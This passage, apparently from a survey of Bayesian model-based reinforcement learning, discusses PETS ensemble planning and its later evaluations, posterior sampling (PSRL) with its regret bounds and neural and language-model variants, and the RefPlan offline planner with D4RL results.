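Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks. The simplest was the cart-pole swing-up (four state dimensions and one action dimension). In two others, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target or push an object (14 state and seven action dimensions). The largest was half-cheetah (17 state and six action dimensions), in which a two-legged robot confined to a vertical plane has to run forward as fast as it can. Its motion changes abruptly because its feet repeatedly hit the ground.

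The main comparison was with model-free algorithms, which learn a policy from experience without learning a dynamics model. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) were two of the leading ones at the time. On all four tasks, PETS reached PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials and 100,000 time steps. On half-cheetah, 100,000 steps are about 17 minutes of simulated running.

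The best-known figures also come from half-cheetah, where PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than SAC and 125 times fewer than PPO. Chua and colleagues gave the SAC figure as 25 in a workshop version of the paper, then as 8 in the version published at NeurIPS later in 2018.

The learning curves show the best reward seen so far in each run, averaged over ten runs. Such a curve can never fall, so it doesn't show trials in which a trained agent did badly. It also rises through luck, even when the agent's skill stays constant. If scores vary randomly around a fixed mean, the best of 100 trials will lie about 2.5 standard deviations above it. The curves therefore show how soon PETS first reached a given score, but not how reliably it did so afterwards.

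### Comparison with Gaussian processes

On the cart-pole, Kamthe and Deisenroth's Gaussian process planner, which combines moment matching with MPC, did slightly better than PETS. Chua and colleagues retrained its model only at the end of each trial, whereas the original method updates the model after every transition, so the original might have had a larger lead.

The Gaussian process required too much computation to run on the other three tasks. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so a hundred times more data requires a million times more computation. It also grows with the square of the number of state dimensions. The Gaussian process also assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, while the networks can predict more noise in some states than in others.

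The Gaussian process thus remained the better way to average over models on a small, smooth task with little data. PETS made a cruder form of averaging possible on tasks where the Gaussian process required too much computation. The success of PETS on half-cheetah does not show that five networks approximate a posterior well, because there was no Gaussian process result to compare it with.

### Better predictions or better averaging?

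To find out which parts of PETS mattered, Chua and colleagues combined four kinds of dynamics model with several ways of simulating trajectories. Deterministic networks output only a mean, while probabilistic networks also output a variance.

| Dynamics model | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | yes | yes | 1 |
| Single probabilistic network | yes | no | 2 |
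| Ensemble of deterministic networks | no | yes | 3 |
| Single deterministic network | no | no | 4 |

The probabilistic ensemble did best on every task except the cart-pole. The models in second and third place were close behind.

The methods of simulating trajectories differed in how much uncertainty they kept. The simplest followed only the mean prediction, with a single particle. Moment matching fitted one Gaussian to all the particles at every step. Distribution sampling fitted a Gaussian to the members' predictions for each particle separately. TS1 and TS∞ kept the particles without fitting a Gaussian to them. Chua and colleagues found that the choice among these methods mattered little compared with the choice of dynamics model, although moment matching was unreliable on half-cheetah.

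These results make it doubtful that averaging over models within the planner was the main source of the gain. A planner that followed the ensemble's mean prediction, and so ignored epistemic uncertainty, did nearly as well as one that sent particles through individual members. The ensemble can still help such a planner, because averaging five predictions cancels some of their errors.

The single probabilistic network came second, which supports the same conclusion because that model has no epistemic uncertainty to average over. The standard tasks also had no added noise, so its variances had little true randomness to describe. The weighting in the loss likely explains its ranking, because it stops a few badly fitted transitions, such as foot impacts, from distorting the rest of the model. Chua and colleagues did not test this explanation.

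The tasks may also have hidden a benefit of averaging rewards over particles. On half-cheetah, the reward at each step is the forward speed minus a penalty on the actions, at least in the version described in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019). If two particles move at speeds 2 and 6, their average reward equals that of one particle moving at speed 4. Averaging rewards then differs from following an average trajectory only to the extent that the dynamics are nonlinear. The difference would be much larger on a task with cliffs or collisions.

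Two further experiments by Chua and colleagues did favour carrying uncertainty through the rollout. With random noise added to the cart-pole's actions, consistent results generally required a probabilistic ensemble and uncertainty propagation. On half-cheetah, planners with deterministic predictions did badly when the horizon was too long, but planners with particles did not. Chua and colleagues explain that the particles spread out over time, so later actions affect the average score less, and the part of the future that the model cannot predict has little influence on the search.

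Long horizons can hurt performance without any model error. Wang and colleagues lengthened the horizon while keeping the number of candidates fixed, and performance often dropped even when the planner used the true simulator. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of the search, since the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Horizons between 20 and 40 steps worked best for both true and learned dynamics.

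Wang and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes close to isolating the model. One planner combined random search with the PETS ensemble, and the other combined it with an ordinary learned model. Their scores after 200,000 time steps, averaged over four runs, fall into a clear pattern:

| Group of tasks | Ensemble scored higher | Ordinary model scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Six simple tasks, such as cart-pole and acrobot | 1 | 5 |
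| Seven locomotion tasks | 7 | 0 |
| Five locomotion tasks in which an episode ends early if the robot falls | 0 | 5 |

On half-cheetah, the ensemble scored 967 and the ordinary model 421. On acrobot, the ordinary model scored higher, at −5 against the ensemble's −72, although several other differences on simple tasks were small. Wang and colleagues conclude that modelling uncertainty is crucial for such planners as tasks get harder. Their scores support this for long locomotion episodes, but not for episodes that can end early, where model-based methods generally did poorly.

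Prediction accuracy cannot explain all of these results either. On a two-legged walking task, random search scored 313 with the ensemble but −1,641 with the true simulator, which makes no prediction errors. Wang and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, so the two random searches may have used different settings. Spreading the particles may also have led a weak search towards action sequences that still worked after small disturbances. The stronger cross-entropy search scored 7,720 with the true simulator but 260 with the ensemble.

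### How PETS fared in later tests

By 2019, PETS no longer seemed to match the best model-free methods. When Wang and colleagues trained it on half-cheetah, its score rose only from 2,795 at 200,000 time steps to 2,876 at a million, while SAC's rose from 4,001 to 6,096. With the true simulator in place of the learned model, the same search averaged 14,777, though scores varied enormously between runs. The learned model was therefore probably limiting PETS's performance.

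Five times more data barely raised the ensemble's score, although the extra data should have improved the ensemble by reducing epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the planner and the model depend on each other. The planner collects data only along the routes it already favors, so the model's errors elsewhere are not corrected. They also suggest that small errors may still accumulate along the rollout, even in an ensemble.

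A successor, MBPO, kept the ensemble but used it to train a policy on short rollouts. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that MBPO could learn higher-dimensional tasks that caused problems for PETS, such as controlling the four-legged robot Ant.

Part of the original performance also depended on the set-up. According to *MBRL-Lib* (2021), a software library that includes a new implementation of PETS, the original code used hand-designed transformations of the inputs and gave the planner the reward function. With unmodified inputs and a learned reward, PETS performed consistently worse than MBPO on half-cheetah but came close to it on the cart-pole. The new implementation also learned the cart-pole faster with deterministic ensembles than with probabilistic ones, while probabilistic ensembles worked better on the other tasks. The cart-pole was also the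 one exception in the 2018 ablation.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also experimented with PETS, found that the version of the physics simulator significantly affected attempts to replicate published results. In *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025), PETS with five members scored 5,394 on half-cheetah, nearly twice the score Wang and colleagues reported. The spread was ±1,441 on half-cheetah, compared with ±0.7 around a score of 196 on the cart-pole, so a handful of runs provides little evidence about small differences in half-cheetah scores.

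### One action sequence for every model

PETS searches for a single action sequence that does well on average across the ensemble. The later actions in that sequence depend on time but not on the state, as Chua and colleagues note in the workshop version. But the agent will observe where it has ended up and plan again. The planner does not account for these future corrections, so it can greatly overestimate how much uncertainty will reduce the reward.

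In the drift example, suppose the agent can also push itself by up to one unit per step in either direction, and its cost is the squared distance from the start after 25 steps. No fixed sequence of pushes can cancel both possible drifts. The best fixed sequence is not to push at all, which has an expected cost of $25^2=625$ under TS∞. But an agent that waits one step and then pushes back against its displacement ends up one unit from the start whichever way the drift goes, so its cost is 1.

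Suppose the agent could take another route, with no drift and a known cost of 100. A planner using TS∞ takes that route, because 100 is less than the 625 it expects from the drift. It misses the much lower-cost option of entering the drift and correcting for it. A planner using TS1 expects a cost of only 25 from the drift, so it enters. If it then pushes back as soon as it has moved off course, its actual cost is about 1.

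In this example, TS1 makes the right choice because two errors partly cancel. It underestimates how far a persistent model error would carry the agent, but planning with a fixed action sequence leaves out the agent's ability to respond. This may help explain why the more faithful TS∞ had no clear advantage in the ablation. However, the errors do not always cancel. If the agent could not push back, as in the cliff example, TS1 would still underestimate the danger.

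Replanning at every step partly corrects this problem, because the agent responds to its new state even though the earlier plan did not account for that response. But replanning cannot undo an initial decision to avoid a promising route. PETS also does not learn during a trial which ensemble members were right, because it retrains the networks only after the trial ends.

It is unclear how much replanning compensates for uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues added strong noise to the observations on half-cheetah, PETS lost 33% of its score, while ME-TRPO, which trains a policy on an ensemble and does not replan, lost 82%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that replanning does compensate for uncertainty. However, the same planner lost 89% when it used the true simulator instead of a learned model, even though it replanned just as often.

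Planning with a policy avoids the problem. PILCO's simulated trajectories already include the policy's reactions, because the policy chooses each action from the predicted state. Nuijten and de Vries use a compromise for their own agent. Each planned action has a fixed part plus a correction proportional to the difference between a simulated trajectory's state and the average state:

$$z_t=\mu_t+K_t(s_{t-1}-\bar s_{t-1})$$

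The agent squashes $z_t$ into the permitted range of actions and adjusts both $\mu_t$ and the gain $K_t$ while planning. In the drift example, a negative gain pushes the particles on the right to the left and those on the left to the right, so one plan can work for both models. The agent outperformed PETS, but it also differed in its model, search and exploration method, so we can't tell from this result how much the correction contributed.

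### Rare failures and undiscovered rewards

Like any planner that maximises an average, PETS can accept a risky plan. It also estimates that average from only 20 particles. If a plan fails 5% of the time, all 20 particles miss the failure with probability $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Among hundreds of similar candidates, the search will tend to pick those whose particles happened to avoid the failure, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

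In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) tested a PETS-style planner in a simulated maze with three bridges over lava, the shortest of which was exposed to random gusts of wind. The planner reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. Adding a penalty for predicted noise raised the success rate to as much as 96% with the same trained model, though very large penalties made the agent too cautious and slow. The penalty applied to aleatoric uncertainty, so the result shows a weakness in averaging over outcomes, not over models.

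Averaging over models does not make an agent explore. Nuijten and de Vries tested PETS on four tasks with sparse rewards, where the agent receives no useful signal until it gets close to the goal. In the tenth episode, PETS spent 42% of its time in the goal region on the cart-pole, 3% on acrobot, and none on the pendulum or on mountain car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Random actions reached the goal region on all four tasks.

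A bonus for visiting states where the ensemble members disagreed raised the share to 27% on the pendulum, 33% on mountain car and 13% on acrobot. It did not help on the cart-pole, and the best weight for the bonus differed between tasks. These versions of PETS used smaller networks than the original, with 64 units per layer, but network size was probably not the main obstacle. With a reward that increased steadily towards the goal, the same planner solved the pendulum in six of ten runs, compared with none under the sparse reward. If every ensemble member predicts the same reward for every candidate plan, the averages are equal and the search cannot rank the plans.

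## PSRL: planning with one sampled model per episode

Unlike PETS, posterior sampling encourages an agent to try actions with uncertain results, because an action that might be very good looks very good under some of the sampled models. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown success rates. Researchers on such problems largely neglected it until experiments around 2010 showed how well it worked. Malcolm Strens had extended it to sequential decisions in 2000, as a heuristic without guarantees. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, renamed Strens's method PSRL ("posterior sampling for reinforcement learning") and proved the first bound on how much reward it loses while learning.

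### The algorithm for a finite problem

Suppose that there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and that the task restarts every $H$ steps. For each state and action, the agent keeps a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities of the possible next states. This distribution has one positive number $\alpha_j$ for each next state $j$, which works like a count. The mean probability of next state $j$ is $\alpha_j/\sum_i\alpha_i$, and random draws vary less as the total count grows. Each episode has four steps:

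1. Draw next-state probabilities for every state and action from the current Dirichlet distributions. If the rewards are unknown, draw them from their own posterior.
2. Compute the optimal policy for this one model, working backwards from the last step with $V_h(s)=\max_a\big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')\big]$ and $V_{H+1}=0$.
3. Follow that policy to the end of the episode.
4. Add 1 to the count of every transition observed, and update the rewards.

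The second step requires on the order of $HS^2A$ operations, or about 1,400 for $H = 20$ steps, $S = 6$ states and $A = 2$ actions. No equally simple recursion finds the policy with the best average return over several models, because the value of a state then depends on which model is true.

Suppose a robot has to cross a river once per episode. Taking the bridge always returns 0.5. Wading returns 1 if the robot arrives, and 0 if it turns back or drifts downstream. The counts for these three outcomes start at (1, 1, 1), so the mean probability of arriving is 1/3. An agent that averages over the posterior takes the bridge every time and never learns anything about wading.

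Under PSRL, the robot wades whenever the sampled probability of arriving exceeds 0.5, which at first happens in 25% of episodes. If the robot arrives once in its first four attempts and turns back three times, the counts become (2, 4, 1) and its chance of wading in each episode falls to 11%. Turning back four more times would then give (2, 8, 1) and reduce the chance to 1%, while four more arrivals would give (6, 4, 1) and raise it to 62%.

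### The bound on regret

Let $M^*$ be the true environment and $\mu^*$ its optimal policy. Let $M_k$ be the model sampled for episode $k$ and $\mu_k$ the policy that is optimal for it. If $V^M_\mu$ is the expected return of policy $\mu$ in environment $M$, the 2013 bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\lceil T/H\rceil}\big(V^{M^*}_{\mu^*}-V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}\big)\Big]=O\big(HS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\big)$$

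Here $T$ is the total number of time steps, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $O$ leaves out a constant factor. The sum is the total regret over all episodes. The expectation also averages over environments drawn from the prior, so this is a bound on Bayesian regret. Since the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, the average regret per step goes to zero as $T$ grows.

The proof depends on one observation. At the start of an episode, the posterior is by definition the distribution of $M^*$ given the data, and the agent draws $M_k$ from that same distribution. The best achievable return therefore has the same expectation in both, $\mathbb{E}[V^{M^*}_{\mu^*}]=\mathbb{E}[V^{M_k}_{\mu_k}]$, which gives

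$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^{M^*}_{\mu^*}-V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{M_k}_{\mu_k}-V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}\big]$$

The left side contains the unknown optimal policy, while the right side involves only the policy the agent follows and compares its predicted return with its true return. Expected regret therefore equals expected disappointment. In the earlier example with five models, the sampled model predicts a return of 8.6 on average and the chosen plan returns 6.24. The difference of 2.36 is also the expected regret on the first try.

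Osband and colleagues then split this disappointment into one-step prediction errors along the route the agent takes, so errors elsewhere in the model do not contribute. After $n$ visits to a state and action, the error there is on the order of $1/\sqrt n$. If a sampled model is badly wrong about the route, the agent loses reward but collects data that correct the model.

PSRL's regret bound is very loose. Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left always works and earns a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. After 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL's regret was 69. With the constant from the proof, the bound for this problem is about 320,000, although the regret cannot exceed 10,000. The bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 16 million steps.

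A different bound was just as loose in *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), which tested PSRL on a simulated online retailer. The bound on regret was about 660,000 over 500 selling seasons, but the actual regret was 37 in the baseline environment and averaged 109 over the prior. Such bounds rule out an agent staying stuck on a bad policy forever, but they help little in predicting how fast it learns.

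The RiverSwim experiment compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that plans as if every poorly known state and action were as good as the data plausibly allow. UCRL2 has a similar regret bound, but its regret on RiverSwim was 1,260, about 18 times PSRL's. On random environments with ten states and five actions, UCRL2's regret was about six times PSRL's.

### Tighter bounds

In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) explained much of this gap. UCRL2 builds a separate confidence interval for each state and action, then assumes the favourable end of every interval at once. If 100 independent estimates each have an error of size $\varepsilon$, the errors partly cancel and their sum is typically about $10\varepsilon$. Assuming that every error is favourable gives $100\varepsilon$ instead. A posterior sample contains errors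 in both directions, so PSRL avoids this excess.

The 2013 proof used confidence intervals from the analysis of UCRL2. A later, direct analysis lowered the bound from $HS\sqrt{AT}$ to $H\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, but it assumed independent Dirichlet priors for the transitions. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that the true rate is $\sqrt{HSAT}$.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the need for such assumptions. It proves that the leading term of unmodified PSRL's Bayesian regret attains the minimax rate, the best that any algorithm can guarantee, for any prior, including one that correlates all the rewards and transitions. Such correlation is normal in robotics, where a single unknown such as friction affects the dynamics in every state. The result covers finite problems. For continuous states, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement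 Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that regret grows more slowly than time even when the state space is unbounded.

### Why the agent keeps its sample for a whole episode

Suppose an agent has to move right ten times in a row to reach a possible reward, and half of the models in the posterior contain this reward. If the agent keeps one sampled model per episode, it reaches the end in half of its episodes. If it samples a new model at every step, it has to draw a favourable one ten times in a row, which happens in one episode out of 1,024. TS∞ and TS1 in PETS differ in a similar way, but here the agent acts on the samples in the real environment.

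*Learning to bid and bundle* also tests a version that draws new models within a season, but reports no known comparable bound for it. Frequent redrawing can still work in a different kind of algorithm. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) proves a regret bound of $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for a method that learns no dynamics model. At every step, the method draws a new long-run value for each available action. These draws have a large variance, $64H^3/(n+1)$ after $n$ visits, so an action the agent has rarely tried often gets the highest value.

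If the sampled model lacks a wall that is really there, the agent may push against the wall until the episode ends, because it keeps the same model until then. In a task that never restarts, the agent needs a rule for when to sample a new model. Osband and colleagues used UCRL2's rule, which starts a new episode when the number of visits to any state-action pair has doubled. On RiverSwim without restarts, PSRL's regret over 10,000 steps was 106, compared with 3,640 for UCRL2.

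### Risk, the prior and changing dynamics

No single PSRL plan is robust to model error, because the agent computes each plan as if the sampled model were correct. The chance that it picks a plan depends on how likely the plan is to be the best, not on how bad the plan would be otherwise. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of being the best route and a 90% chance of destroying the robot. PSRL takes the shortcut in the first episode with probability 10%, so it has a 9% chance of destroying the robot in that episode. An agent that averages returns over the possible models would avoid the shortcut unless the possible gain were enormous.

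The regret bound counts the destruction as one bad episode and assumes the next episode starts as usual. PSRL becomes reliable only by learning from such episodes, so it is a poor choice when the first failure is final or there is only one attempt.

The guarantee also depends on the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a bound on average regret still allows slow learning in particular hard environments, and lists later variants that add optimism to address this. If the true environment has prior probability $p$, the expected regret there can be up to $1/p$ times the Bayesian bound, so a probability of 1% weakens the guarantee a hundredfold. If the prior excludes the true environment, there is no guarantee, because data cannot raise a probability of zero.

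All these results assume that the dynamics stay fixed. If the dynamics change, PSRL takes longer to adapt the more experience it has of the old ones. Suppose the robot at the river has arrived in 90 of 100 attempts, and then a dam upstream makes wading impossible. Its counts are 91 for arriving and 12 for the other two outcomes together. The estimated probability of arriving falls to 0.5 only after 79 more failures, and even then the robot wades in about half of its episodes.

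### Versions with neural networks

For a neural network, neither the exact posterior nor the exact optimal policy is within reach. Fan and Ming (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling*, made the posterior manageable by restricting it to the last layer. Their method, MPC-PSRL, trains a network to predict changes in the state and uses its last hidden layer as a vector of features $\phi(s,a)$. It then models each predicted quantity as $y=w^\top\phi(s,a)+\varepsilon$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_p$, the posterior has a closed form:

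$$w\mid\mathcal D\sim\mathcal N\big(\sigma^{-2}\Lambda^{-1}\Phi Y,\;\Lambda^{-1}\big),\qquad \Lambda=\sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top+\Sigma_p^{-1}$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the features of the observed transitions, and $Y$ contains the observed values of $y$. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one $w$ for each predicted quantity, including the reward. It then plans with MPC and the cross-entropy method, as PETS does, but uses the same sampled model until the episode ends.

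Fan and Ming proved a Bayesian regret bound of $H^{3/2}d\sqrt T$ for linear models, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the total number of state and action dimensions. Their version for nonlinear problems replaces $d$ with the number of features and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in those features. In practice, the network learns the features from the same scarce data, and the posterior does not include uncertainty about them.

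The experiments used five runs per task. MPC-PSRL learned faster than PETS and MBPO on noisy versions of cart-pole and pendulum, and on two tasks with a seven-joint robot arm. On cart-pole and pendulum without noise, the methods did not differ significantly when the planner was given the reward function. Fan and Ming attribute the faster learning to both a better estimate of uncertainty and the use of one sample per episode. MPC-PSRL differs from PETS in both respects, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

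Sasso, Conserva and Rauber (2023) applied the same last-layer posterior to Atari games in *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, PSDRL, compresses each screen into a latent state and predicts the next latent state and reward. They trained it on 55 games for a million steps each, about 18 hours of play, with three random seeds. They compared it with DreamerV2, a strong world-model agent that does not use posterior sampling, and with two methods that keep a distribution over value functions instead of models. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is a professional player's score, except in the last row, where 100% is the human world record.

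| Score over 55 games | PSDRL | DreamerV2 | Bootstrapped DQN with priors | Successor Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, relative to a professional | 23% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Mean, relative to a professional | 58% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Mean, relative to the world record | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

PSDRL clearly outperformed the two value-based methods. Whether it also outperformed DreamerV2 depends on the measure, partly because a few games with very high scores can dominate a mean.

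To test the sampling itself, Sasso and colleagues ran some of the games with the single trained network in place of the sampled model, and added random actions for exploration. In Freeway, where rewards are rare, PSDRL quickly learned the optimal policy. The version without sampling learned much more slowly when it took many random actions, and settled on a worse policy when it took few. This is better evidence for posterior sampling than the comparison with DreamerV2, because the architecture stayed the same.

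PSDRL also differs from PSRL in that it keeps training one value network across all sampled models, because training a new one from scratch for each sample worked worse, even with about 60% more computation in total. It also redraws the model after a fixed number of steps instead of once per episode. The latest sample affects behaviour mainly through a one-step prediction of the reward and next state. Sasso and colleagues acknowledge that this can limit exploration, which depends on the agent being able to change its behaviour radically with each new sample. The regret bounds do not cover this scheme.

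### Language-model agents

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) replaces the mathematical posterior with a written summary of what the agent knows about the environment and how uncertain it is. One language model reads the summary and writes a single plausible hypothesis. A second chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true, and a third revises the summary after the episode. In Wordle, for example, the hypothesis is one possible target word.

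They tested the agent on Wordle and on a combination lock with 720 possible codes and eight attempts. It needed fewer attempts than three earlier designs for language-model agents, although none of its prompts asked for exploration. In a customer-service task, the language model wrote its own prior, a list of possible causes of the customer's problem. The list sometimes left out the true cause, which violated the requirement that the prior must not exclude the true environment, and the agent then did not clearly outperform the other designs. Once the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, the agent did far better than the others.

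The agent did worse when transitions were random. On a RiverSwim chain shortened to three states, it kept losing reward at a nearly constant rate when it used GPT-4o, but matched ordinary PSRL when it used o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length. With four states, it failed even with o1-mini. Its hypotheses kept including transitions that did not exist, and it often planned badly even when the hypothesis was accurate. Arumugam and Griffiths expected stronger language models than these two from 2024 to fix these problems.

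One limit comes from posterior sampling itself, so a better language model would not remove it. In another test, one of ten actions gave a reward of 1 and the other nine gave nothing. An eleventh action gave at most 0.5, but the exact amount revealed which of the ten was the good one. A posterior sampler never takes this action because it is not the best choice under any hypothesis. Instead, it tries the ten actions one by one and loses 4.5 in reward on average before it finds the right one. Taking the revealing action first loses only about 0.85. A variant that weighed expected loss against information gained found this strategy in all ten trials.

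## Reflect-then-Plan: updating beliefs about the dynamics while acting

PETS and PSRL revise their models only between episodes. If a robot's motor fails halfway through an episode, the robot has to finish the episode with an outdated model. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed RefPlan, a planner that updates a belief about the dynamics at every time step.

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out during training. Most methods keep the policy close to the actions in the data, because predictions about other actions are unreliable. The resulting policy is often cautious and copes badly with unfamiliar states. RefPlan leaves this policy unchanged and adds planning at deployment. Jeong and colleagues call the method "doubly Bayesian" because it infers one posterior over environments and another over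 plans.

### From recent experience to a belief

RefPlan represents what the agent does not know about the environment as a latent variable $m$, a vector of 16 numbers. A recurrent encoder takes in the states, actions and rewards of the episode so far, $\tau_{:t}$, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian belief $q(m\mid\tau_{:t})$. A decoder predicts the next state and reward from the current state, the action and a value of $m$. Both networks' weights stay fixed after training, so updating the belief takes only one pass through the encoder.

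The design comes from Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*. In RefPlan's version, training maximises the following quantity at each time step (leaving out a term for the starting state):

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim q(\cdot\mid\tau_{:t})}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{t}\log\hat p(s_{h+1},r_h\mid s_h,a_h,m)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\big\|\,q(m\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big)$$

The sum is large if $m$ helps the decoder predict the observed transitions. The KL divergence penalizes changes in the belief since the previous step, so the encoder learns to change the belief only when the predictions improve enough. The weight $\beta$ is 0.1, and the belief starts as a standard normal distribution.

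VariBAD's decoder also has to predict the rest of the episode, which trains the encoder to make inferences about states the agent has not reached yet. RefPlan's decoder predicts only the past and the next state, because Jeong and colleagues found that this made it more accurate. Accuracy matters because RefPlan plans with its decoder, whereas VariBAD discards its decoder after training. RefPlan therefore freezes the encoder after joint training and trains the decoder further on next-state prediction. It trains the decoder as an ensemble of 20 networks and keeps the 14 with the lowest validation error.

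### Planning as inference

The usual question in planning is which action sequence has the highest return. RefPlan asks instead which sequences are probable, given that the outcome is good. Let $\mathcal O$ be the event that every step of a plan is optimal, and assume that its probability is proportional to $\exp(\kappa R)$, where $R$ is the plan's predicted return. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\mathbf a\mid\mathcal O,m)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\kappa R(\mathbf a,m)\big)\,p(\mathbf a)$$

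The prior $p(\mathbf a)$ is the probability that the base policy would produce the sequence $\mathbf a$. If $\kappa=0$, the average plan is the base policy's average. As $\kappa$ grows, the planner moves towards picking the best candidate.

At each time step, RefPlan works as follows:

1. Encode the episode so far and draw $L$ values $m_1,\dots,m_L$ from the belief.
2. Draw $N$ action sequences from the base policy, optionally with a little added noise. The decoder supplies the intermediate states, with $m$ set to its mean.
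3. Simulate every sequence under every $m_j$, keeping that value up to the horizon, and compute the predicted return $R_{n,j}$.
4. Turn the returns into weights and compute the average plan

$$\mathbf a^*=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\exp(\kappa R_{n,j})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\kappa R_{i,j})}\;\mathbf a^{(n)}$$

5. Execute the first action, add the observed transition to the history and start again.

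The outer average marginalises out the belief. Jeong and colleagues tried 1, 4, 8 and 16 samples of $m$ and chose the number separately for each task. With four samples and a horizon of four steps, RefPlan took about 19 milliseconds per decision on one RTX 3090 graphics card. This time grows in proportion to the horizon, but less than proportionally with the number of samples, because the card simulates the samples in parallel.

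Suppose a robot is choosing among three strengths of push on a floor that may be dry or wet, and $\kappa=1$. A hard push works best on a dry floor but makes the robot slip on a wet one.

| Push | Return if dry | Weight if dry | Return if wet | Weight if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.09 |

The weighted average push is 0.83 for the dry floor and 0.37 for the wet one. If three of four samples from the belief describe a dry floor, the robot pushes with strength $(3\times0.83+0.37)/4=0.72$. If it then slips a few times and three of the four samples describe a wet floor, the strength falls to 0.48, even though the candidates and the networks are the same.

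### Averaging plans instead of returns

RefPlan finds a good plan for each model and then averages the plans, whereas the posterior averaging defined earlier scores each plan by its mean return over the models. Suppose there is a rock ahead, and the agent does not know whether the path to its left or the one to its right is open. The plan is to steer left under one model and right under the other, and the average of these plans goes straight into the rock. If the open path is worth 10 and everything else 0, the mean return is 5 for left, 5 for right and 0 for straight on, so a planner that averaged returns would choose left or right.

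Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that drawing a plan from the posterior may be better than averaging when several distinct plans are good. Averaging is less risky when the candidates are all similar. In their experiments, the added noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01 or 0.05, so the candidates usually stayed close to what the base policy would do. For the same reason, RefPlan can't find a good plan that the base policy would hardly ever produce.

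The exponential weights also favour plans with more variable returns. With $\kappa=1$, a plan that certainly returns 1 has weight $e\approx2.7$ before normalisation. A plan that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same mean return but an average weight of 4.2. RefPlan subtracts a penalty where the decoder's ensemble members disagree about the return. This discourages risky plans when the dynamics are uncertain, but RefPlan is therefore not a pure average over models.

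Rollouts are only two or four steps long. A value function from the base policy's training estimates the return after that, and it does not take $m$ as an input. The belief can therefore affect a plan's score only through the rewards within the rollout and the state in which it ends. With a constant reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the first four steps contribute about 4% of the total discounted return.

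RefPlan treats its current belief as fixed until the planning horizon, so it gives an action no credit for revealing useful information. VariBAD instead trains a policy that takes the belief as an input, which can learn to explore. Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a small grid with a hidden goal. From the third episode on, it performed as well as an agent that knew the goal's location, while posterior sampling needed six episodes to reach that level.

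### How much comes from planning and how much from the belief

The main tests used D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets, with three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Each robot has five datasets, ranging from random actions to a mixture that includes an expert's actions. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a policy that SAC learned by interacting with the environment. Jeong and colleagues trained five kinds of base policy on each dataset, using three random seeds. Two of these, CQL and EDAC, learn without a dynamics model, while the other three, MOPO, COMBO and MAPLE, also learn from data generated by one.

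*Reflect-then-Plan* compares RefPlan with the base policy alone and with LOOP, a planner from *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020). LOOP also samples sequences near the base policy and weights them by their exponentiated return, but it does not update a belief about the dynamics during an episode. The table gives averages over the 15 datasets.

| Base policy | Alone | With LOOP | With RefPlan |
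|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.6 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| EDAC | 76.4 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| MOPO | 64.8 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| COMBO | 70.9 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
| MAPLE | 63.6 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
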